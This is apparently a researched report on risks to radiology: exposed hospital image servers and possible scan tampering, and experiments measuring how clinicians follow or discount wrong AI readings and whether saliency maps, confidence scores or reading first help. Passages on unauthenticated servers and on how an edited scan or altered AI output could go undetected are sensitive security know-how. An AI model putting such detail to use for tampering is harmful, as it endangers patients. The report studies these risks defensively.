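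Insurers report more AI-generated images in claims, though not specifically scans. According to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*, the British insurer Aviva has seen the increase particularly in motor insurance. TribLive reports that the American health insurer Highmark is adding software that looks for anomalies in medical images, but this is a precaution and does not mean that Highmark has caught anyone.

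In an authorised hospital test, Mirsky and colleagues showed that tampering is possible by connecting a small device to the radiology network and intercepting scans of a medical dummy.

The remaining claims are warnings, not reports of cases. Tordjman told AuntMinnie that hackers inside a hospital network could insert synthetic images to change diagnoses, or cause chaos by making the whole record unreliable. Cronshaw and Williams wrote that fake images could appear in patients' records and lead to the wrong treatment. These researchers' concerns about lawsuits and scientific papers are also predictions.

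None of these cases involves a patient harmed by a manipulated scan. This is consistent with Kelly and colleagues' 2023 statement that no such attack had happened outside research, but it does not prove that none has.

### How exposed are hospital image systems?

Some image servers accept connections from anyone on the internet. For the most careful recent count, *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) searched the internet in January 2026 for systems using the DICOM standard. They found 6,646 apparent systems but discarded 2,625 (39%) as noise, including test servers and honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to record what intruders do. Of the remaining 4,021, all but 42 accepted a connection without checking who was connecting.

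That leaves 3,979 open systems, but most of them may not be in hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. Their method for identifying owners was incomplete, so the real numbers are probably higher. For ethical reasons, they did not try to open or change any records, so they presumed that the scans could be tampered with but did not test this. About half of the systems were unreachable by April, and most of those seem to have been temporary or to have changed address.

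In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found a similar total of 3,627 servers in more than 100 countries in November and December 2025, a third of them in the United States. They work for a company that sells security products, and they list altered images as a possible consequence but cite no case.

The two totals agree less closely than they seem to. Huq and Alves included 1,175 servers that did not identify their software, while Yaben and colleagues removed 1,194 such systems as suspected decoys. Applying the same rule to Huq and Alves's total would reduce it to about 2,450. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 exposed DICOM servers with a quick search, but the methods differ too much to tell whether the problem has grown.

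An open server makes tampering possible but does not show that it has happened. Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy servers for 324 days, each stocked with invented patient records. After removing irrelevant traffic, they found 15 attempts to copy the entire patient list, from three sources. Twelve came from an academic institution that claims to do only harmless scanning. Yaben and colleagues report no attempt to alter a scan, but experienced intruders could easily recognise the decoys, and the software imitated only part of what a real image server does.

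Criminals do get into hospital systems by other routes. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, which forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances. Those attackers wanted the hospitals to notice the attack, because otherwise nobody would have paid a ransom.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful edit would look like an ordinary medical event. If someone erased a tumour and doctors found it a year later, they would probably record a missed cancer. Missed cancers are common enough to raise no suspicion. Evans and colleagues cite rates of 20% to 30% for breast screening. A reviewer who checked the stored scan would find no tumour and might conclude that the cancer had developed since.

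A hospital is more likely to discover that a tumour was injected, because a biopsy or a new scan may contradict the altered one. Even then, it would probably first suspect a mix-up between patients, a fault in the scanner or a nodule that had healed. It could prove tampering only by comparing the scan with a trusted original or using another technical check. Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital's image system use digital signatures, which are one such check.

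The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that hospital scans are not being manipulated. If each manipulated scan had a 1% chance of being discovered, recognised as tampering and made public, there would still be a 37% chance that nobody had heard of any after 100 such scans. The 1% is invented for illustration, and any other figure would be too until hospitals start checking scans for tampering.

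There are still good reasons to think tampering is rare. Stealing records or locking a hospital out of its computers is a proven way to make money, and a fraudster can often forge a report more easily than a scan. Those reasons apply less to someone who wants to harm or frighten a particular patient, and such a person would gain most from leaving no trace.

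## How often do clinicians follow a wrong AI reading?

In experiments, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice they received on chest X-rays. Breast screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had left those cancers unmarked. However, 227 radiologists who worked with a fairly accurate AI gave its predictions too little weight on average, so clinicians do not simply defer to software. Researchers planted some of the wrong readings in these experiments and the rest were ordinary AI mistakes, so none came from a manipulated image.

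### How an AI reading affects the search for disease

According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers first described automation bias, which later appeared among clinicians using decision-support software. In image reading, it leads to errors of commission, in which a clinician accepts a false finding, and errors of omission, in which she misses something the AI did not mark. For example, a radiologist might diagnose cancer in a normal mammogram because the AI circled part of it, or miss a tumour because the AI did not circle it.

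Marks on a scan change where a radiologist looks and for how long. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes supposedly drawn by an AI. When a box correctly surrounded a nodule, their eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. All three found more of these nodules with the boxes than without them. They also looked over more of the lungs and took about five seconds longer per X-ray, so the boxes did not make them careless in general.

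A similar experiment on mammograms, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists with AI support were more accurate, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Concentrating on the marked areas saves effort when the marks are right, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer somewhere else.

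Advice can also change how much evidence a clinician needs to make a diagnosis. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest that doctors anchor on a proposed diagnosis and then look for features that confirm it. If a box marks an ambiguous shadow, they may make a diagnosis that they might not have made from the shadow alone.

A clinician can become more confident without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their opinions of mammograms after seeing an AI reading. When they changed their assessment, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI, which the article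 describes as possible "passive reassurance".

Radiologists differ widely in how they respond to a wrong AI reading. Matsumoto and colleagues deliberately left some nodules unmarked and put boxes around harmless structures such as overlapping ribs. On 12 X-rays with an unmarked nodule and no other box, one of the three radiologists, who had five years of experience, found two nodules, compared with eight in the session without boxes. On 12 X-rays with a false box and no nodule, the same radiologist correctly cleared two, compared with seven without the boxes. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules in the session with boxes and rejected nearly all the false boxes. The radiologist who followed the boxes typically took about five seconds per X-ray, while the other two took 13 to 15. With only three readers, the link between speed and following the boxes could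 be a coincidence.

### Mammograms with planted wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the most widely cited experiment on automation bias in radiology, tested whether experience protects against that bias. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious the findings on a breast image are. The categories help doctors decide whether a woman needs more images or a biopsy.

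The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
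|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). (The percentages in the last column fit 11 mammograms per reader but not 12, so the researchers may have left one out of the analysis.)

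All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% may overstate the harm from wrong AI suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions, which may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. A radiologist who chose a category next to the correct one would also have been marked wrong, even if the diagnosis was right. Some radiologists may also have made mistakes that didn't come from following the AI.

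The cases in which the AI proposed too high a category provide better evidence that its suggestions influenced the radiologists. More experienced readers were less swayed in these cases. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, found the same pattern. Nine readers each checked 20 brain MRI scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced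 readers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying Dratsch and colleagues' percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The AI's suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the main set, which could in principle have made the radiologists more suspicious of it than of a hospital system that was nearly always right. But the radiologists did not know whether their own answers were correct, so they may not have noticed how often the AI was wrong.

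### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

Experience offered much less protection when the AI failed to mark a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested ten readers from England's national breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years of experience. This time, the wrong readings were real mistakes by a commercial AI from Lunit.

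The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same 60 with AI at least six weeks later. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more. The researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors. They used biopsy results or three years of follow-up to determine whether each woman had cancer.

| What the AI had done | Cases | Typical reader without AI | Typical reader with AI |
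|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Found 71% of the cancers | Found 39% |
| Marked a healthy breast | 14 | Cleared 21% of the women | Cleared 39% |
| Marked a cancer correctly | 26 | not given here | not given here |
| Correctly marked nothing | 6 | not given here | not given here |

The percentages are medians, so the typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers when working alone and five or six with the AI. Because the comparison uses the same readers and the same images, it measures harm more directly than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues does.

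Surprisingly, false marks made readers less likely to recall healthy women. The AI's scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to follow up when reading alone. With the AI, only two did, although it marked three areas. It scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and such low scores might have reassured readers who were already worried. If so, the readers were following the AI in both groups of cases.

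The AI session always came second, so readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall women by then. That would also explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Detection rates for the 26 correctly marked cancers could help settle this, because a general reluctance should have lowered those too.

The eye-tracking data fit the idea that readers searched less when the AI had missed a cancer. In those cases they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the difference is about one fixation in a 30-second reading, which seems too small to explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer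 and decided it was not suspicious enough because the AI had not marked it.

Readers also looked at each spot for slightly less time in the cases with false marks, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' abstract attributes this change to the false marks, but AuntMinnie attributes it to the missed cancers. Correct AI readings did not change the readers' fixations, according to Hall.

The 39% applies only to cancers that this AI missed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test because the researchers had selected for such cases. Hall adds that the readers had a lot of experience with mammograms but little with AI. More practice might teach them where the software fails or make them rely on it more.

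### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Gaube and colleagues tested whether doctors respond to the content of advice or to its supposed source. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor examined eight cases online, each with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis. The proposed diagnosis was wrong in two cases, chosen at random for each doctor.

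Human experts wrote all the advice. In half of the experiment, the advice was attributed to "CHEST-AI", described as a deep-learning model, and in the other half to "Dr. S. Johnson", described as an experienced radiologist. Both were said to perform on a par with experts in the field. Each doctor saw only one of the two names.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other doctors were about 38 points less accurate. Believing the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

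Radiologists nevertheless rated the supposed AI's advice as lower in quality than the supposed colleague's. Their stated scepticism did not stop them from following it, so asking radiologists whether they trust an AI could give a hospital a misleading idea of how much it influences them.

The published figures also make it possible to count how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

| Group | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Accepted one | Accepted neither | Wrong advice accepted overall |
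|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 radiologists | 38 | 61 | 39 | 50% |
| 127 other doctors | 53 | 52 | 22 | 62% |

The experiment gives little reason to divide radiologists into followers and sceptics, although Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors in the first column as "susceptible" and emphasise how much individuals differed. Each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice. If all 138 radiologists had decided by coin toss, about 35 would have accepted both and about 35 neither. The actual numbers were close to this, at 38 and 39. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would accept wrong advice.

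The difficulty of the case also mattered. Whether the advice was right or wrong made a large difference for two X-rays with disease in places that doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A doctor who did not think to check those places had no evidence of her own to challenge the advice.

The form of the question may have encouraged agreement, because doctors first said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis and had to supply another only if they disagreed. The task took 10 to 15 minutes, no patient depended on it, and the sample was mostly younger doctors. On the other hand, rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong, so true accuracy under wrong advice may have been lower than reported.

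In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, as in Dratsch and colleagues', every case came with advice, so the 40-point gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The experiment does show that wrong advice from a human colleague would do much the same harm as wrong advice from AI, at least if the colleague gave it before the doctor had formed an opinion. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors normally consult colleagues after looking at the case themselves.

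### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists usually adjust their estimates too little towards an AI's prediction. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some with an AI's predictions and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. The AI gave the probability of each disease, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

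The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which is a reasonable standard but does not prove what was wrong with each patient. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its readings.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did improve accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but they reduced it when they fell in the uncertain middle range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the disease.

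To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own opinion. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A likelihood ratio describes how much more often the AI gives a certain score to patients with the disease than to patients without it. Using logarithms of both, the model that best fitted the answers was:

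log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues call the weight of 0.26 automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. A radiologist combining the evidence perfectly would also count only what the AI's score added to what she already knew. The radiologists in the experiment behaved as if the score were entirely separate evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

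### Why under-use and harmful deference occur together

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease, and the AI puts one patient's probability at 40%. Taken alone, that score multiplies the odds by six. But the radiologist has already noticed the shadow that caused it, recognised it as overlapping ribs and put the probability at 5%. The score adds no new information, so she should stay at 5%. If she gave it full weight as separate evidence, she would move to 24%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she moves to 11%, which is still worse than her original estimate, even though she has given the AI only about a quarter of the weight that separate evidence would warrant.

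At 11%, she would probably still send the patient home. The radiologists' recommendations in the experiment suggest that the typical one considered a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering follow-up once the probability of disease passes about 33%. If she had started at 25%, the same score would have moved her to 38% and changed her decision. In a close case, then, a small influence on her opinion can change the patient's care.

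Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by comparing how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would adjust her answer with how she should adjust it.

| Adjustment by a radiologist who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too large | 25% | 0.095 lower |
| In the right direction but larger than it should be | 52% | 0.032 higher |
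| In the wrong direction | 23% | 0.042 higher |

Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. Error fell enough in a quarter of the readings to offset smaller increases in the rest, so the average barely changed. The grouping depends on the researchers' estimates of what each radiologist knew, but the changes in error come directly from the experiment. The effect also differed between radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with AI.

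These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues, who looked separately at cases in which the advice was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over right, wrong and uncertain predictions. Agarwal's radiologists also saw the advice as a probability, which can shift an opinion slightly in either direction, while the doctors in the other two experiments saw a definite category or diagnosis they could simply accept.

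Evidence from ordinary practice also suggests that radiologists discount AI. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial in which human readers and an AI, also made by Lunit, checked the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. A panel of radiologists then decided which of the flagged women needed further tests. The panel was up to three times more likely to trust a human's flag than the AI's. The multi-society statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm.

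Doubting an AI's flags protects patients from false alarms (errors of commission) but not from cancers the AI fails to flag (errors of omission). The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment also rejected many of the AI's false marks, but they missed more of the cancers it had not marked. Experienced breast radiologists may therefore doubt an AI's findings but trust it too much when it finds nothing. This is only the best interpretation of several different studies, because no single experiment here has tested both tendencies against a proper control.

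Radiologists can be right to trust an AI reading that finds nothing, since most such readings are correct. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts Taib and colleagues' results with a study published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He presents the two results as conflicting and says the human reader reconciles them. The choice of cases may be a simpler explanation, because Taib and colleagues' main result concerns only the cancers the AI missed.

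Suppose an AI leaves ten of every 100 cancers unmarked, and radiologists' detection of those ten falls from 71% to 39%. They would miss about three more cancers. If the AI also helped them find four more of the 90 it marked, the hospital's overall detection rate would improve, but women whose cancers the AI missed would be less likely to have them detected than if their radiologists had worked alone.

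## What makes clinicians less likely to follow a wrong AI reading?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether explaining an AI reading helps clinicians reject it when it is wrong. Six breast radiologists followed wrong advice roughly half as often when they saw coloured maps of the areas that influenced the AI. Similar maps made no significant difference in a much larger experiment with hospital clinicians. There is less evidence for other common suggestions, such as reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer, displaying the AI's confidence, and training clinicians on its failures.

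### Maps that halved the errors

The six radiologists saw saliency maps, which are coloured overlays showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI. The maps came from a method called Grad-CAM, which uses the visual patterns that a neural network detects. For each pattern, the network has a grid recording where in the image it found the pattern and how strongly. Grad-CAM calculates how much strengthening each pattern would raise the AI's score for a given answer, and uses the result as that pattern's weight:

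saliency at a point = weight₁ × pattern₁ + weight₂ × pattern₂ + …

Points with a positive total get a colour, and higher totals get stronger colours. The map shows where the AI found support for its answer, but not whether that support makes medical sense.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, which Pesapane and colleagues published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Each radiologist examined the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with a category suggested by an AI, and finally with the category and a map. The categories resembled those of the BI-RADS scale. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step, making them wrong but still plausible.

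For half of the altered cases, the readers saw the AI's category before deciding. For the other half, they decided first, then saw the category and could change their minds.

| Type of error | AI category alone | AI category with map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong category shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first answer to match a wrong category | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

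Less experienced radiologists made more of these errors and benefited most from the maps.

| Experience | Followed a wrong category shown first | Changed a correct first answer | Followed a wrong category shown first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 35.0% | about 17% |
| High | 30.0% | 28.3% | about 17% |

The figures for medium experience are calculated from the totals. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusual reader could account for much of the difference between groups.

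The size of the benefit is uncertain. The odds of following a wrong category shown first were 62% lower with the maps based on the counts, but 44% lower in the researchers' adjusted statistical model. The session with maps also came last, after the readers had seen every mammogram twice and used the AI once, so they may have known the images better or become warier of the AI. No comparison group used the AI twice without maps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of practice.

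The maps do not seem to have made the radiologists reject the AI indiscriminately. On the mammograms with unaltered categories, they were 90.1% accurate with the AI and maps, and 86.2% accurate alone. Pesapane and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that such errors can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often they happen in screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

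### Maps that made little difference

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

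According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, six with AI and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the AI cases and from models that the researchers had trained to be biased in the other three, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see saliency maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

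| AI prediction | Accuracy without map | Accuracy with map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
| From the standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| From a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With a biased model, the maps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points by which the biased predictions lowered accuracy.

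The researchers had expected the maps to expose the bias. For patients over 80, a map might highlight low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such maps obviously wrong and was surprised they made so little difference. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

The clinicians may not have known what an odd map meant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. None of the clinicians were radiologists, who might be quicker to notice that a highlighted area is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

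### Boxes and example images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* covers a 2024 experiment by Yi, Huang and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's diagnosis. A local explanation put a box around the part of the chest X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the proposed disease from another patient.

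The readers were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each examined eight cases, two of which came with wrong advice. The cases and the advice came from the earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI.

| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanation | Accuracy with global explanation |
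|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better than example images when the AI's advice was correct. When it was wrong, doctors gave the right diagnosis in 45 of 191 readings (24%) with boxes and 62 of 238 (26%) with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, where the AI reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, more doctors were right with an example image. In another, where it reported a nodule on an X-ray showing a broken rib, more were right with a box.

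Neither kind of explanation prevented most of the errors. Every doctor received one or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than no explanation. Some errors also had little to do with the AI, since doctors missed the broken rib in nearly half of the readings even when the AI's advice was correct.

The boxes made doctors agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with an example image. They did not rate the boxed advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence.

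### Why the results conflict

The studies produced their wrong answers in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model produced both the prediction and the map, so the two were consistent, and a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was medically irrelevant. In the experiment by Yi, Huang and colleagues, people drew the boxes to fit the proposed diagnosis, even when it was wrong. Pesapane and colleagues changed the category after the AI had analysed the mammogram.

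AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether the researchers used the maps from the AI's original analysis or made new ones to match the altered categories. They could have made new ones, because Grad-CAM can produce a map for an answer that the AI did not choose. If they used the original maps, some would have contradicted the altered category. For example, the AI might have rated a mammogram as probably harmless and produced a map with only faint, scattered colour. If the researchers then raised the category to suspicious, a radiologist would look for the suspicious area on the map and not find one.

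When a real AI makes a mistake, the same calculation usually produces both the wrong answer and its map, so the two are unlikely to contradict each other. If the maps in this experiment came from the original analysis, the experiment mainly measured how well radiologists notice a contradiction they would rarely see at work, which limits how far the result applies.

Pesapane's readers could also have done better because they specialized in the images they were reading and the AI's answer was only one step off. Many radiologists took part in the 2024 experiment too, but the wrong advice there often named a different disease.

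*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides some evidence that explanations help. In its experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those shown explanations of the AI's answers had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who were not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, which implies that the explanations helped radiologists clear more of the healthy ones, about 77% instead of 68%. These figures combine right and wrong AI readings, so they do not show how often explanations helped radiologists catch an AI error.

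The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less encouraging study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the map was not significant. The maps again came last, so practice did not produce a large improvement either. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

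Much of the research also measures whether explanations increase trust, which helps only if the AI is right. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found that perceived trust increased significantly in four of seven imaging studies. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* predicted that radiologists would use an AI's recommendations more often if they could see its reasoning. A hospital worried about wrong AI readings needs explanations that also lead clinicians to reject more of them.

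An explanation of an AI reading can help clinicians catch only the kinds of error it shows. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not how the AI had used them to determine the cancer's stage.

The evidence fits the idea that maps help specialists when the map visibly conflicts with the AI's answer, but there is much less reason to expect them to help when a wrong answer comes with a plausible map.

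### Would a map help if the image were false?

A saliency map would probably not protect a clinician from being misled by a well-edited scan. If someone injects a convincing tumour, the AI will probably report it and the map will highlight it. If someone removes a lung tumour, the AI has nothing to highlight, so the map gives the clinician no reason to doubt the scan.

If an intruder changed only the AI's category on its way back to the radiologist, much as Pesapane and colleagues changed the categories, the unaltered map might reveal the change. An intruder who could also change the map could remove that clue.

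An attack that alters only the AI's copy of the scan might produce a map that looks odd next to the genuine image. But clinicians in Jabbour's study gained little from maps that were meant to look odd. None of these experiments used manipulated images, so applying their results to manipulated scans is inference.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the scan and record their impression before seeing the AI's answer, so that they can compare the two instead of starting from the AI's.

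Their own results offer little support for having readers answer before seeing the AI's category as a way to prevent errors. Without maps, readers followed a wrong category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before answering, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterward. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The second figure may understate the problem, because only readers whose first answer was correct could make this error. If they were right about 86% of the time, as they were on the other mammograms when working alone, they changed about 39% of their correct answers.

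Looking at the X-ray before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to keep doctors from following wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, doctors also had to open the X-ray first, though they did not have to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and they still got only about a quarter of the cases right when the advice was wrong.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI reading might be more useful when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. A radiologist who had already found the cancer would have to reject her own finding to miss it. Pesapane and colleagues altered categories instead of removing marks, so their results do not show whether reading first would help when a mark is missing.

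Recording a clinician's first impression would also let a hospital see when the AI had changed a diagnosis and whether the change was right. However, this adds work, and some systems, such as Chatterjee and colleagues', aim for the AI reading to come first.

Another option is to have the AI read first and a person check its reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared human second readers who read scans after an AI with those who read them after another person. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI.

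Gaube and colleagues found no such difference, but they changed only the name attached to the advice, whereas this study used real AI and human readings. The AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. The AI also raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%). The second readers dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

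### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score can warn clinicians about a wrong AI reading only if scores tend to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, the researchers chose scores at random between 65% and 94% for both right and wrong advice. The experiment could therefore test how doctors react to a score, but not whether an informative score would help them catch errors.

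When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were particularly influenced by a precise box shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. The confidence scores did not significantly affect how confident the doctors felt or how useful they found the advice.

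Low AI confidence scores do not always make clinicians more careful, and may even have reassured worried readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Confidence scores are also a poor guide to whether an image is genuine. An AI gave high scores to the fake chest X-rays that Mangaokar and colleagues used, and a clinician who saw those scores would have had more reason to believe the false diagnosis.

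### Asking doctors to judge the AI

A simpler approach is to ask clinicians, before they make a diagnosis, whether they think the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 doctors and 20 written medical histories. Each history came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI, and half of the lists included the correct one. The doctors had three minutes per case, and ten of them also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

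The question did not improve their diagnoses. The doctors who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that was not significant. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, the doctors still believed it was there in 64 of 100 readings. They were much better at recognising a list that included it, which they did in 87 of 100 readings.

Telling doctors to question the AI does not give them the information they need to do so. Sakamoto and colleagues note that the doctors in their study received no warning when they were trusting the AI too much, unlike participants in an earlier drone simulation, where warnings had helped. Their study was small and used no images, so it provides only indirect evidence about radiology.

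### Training and accountability

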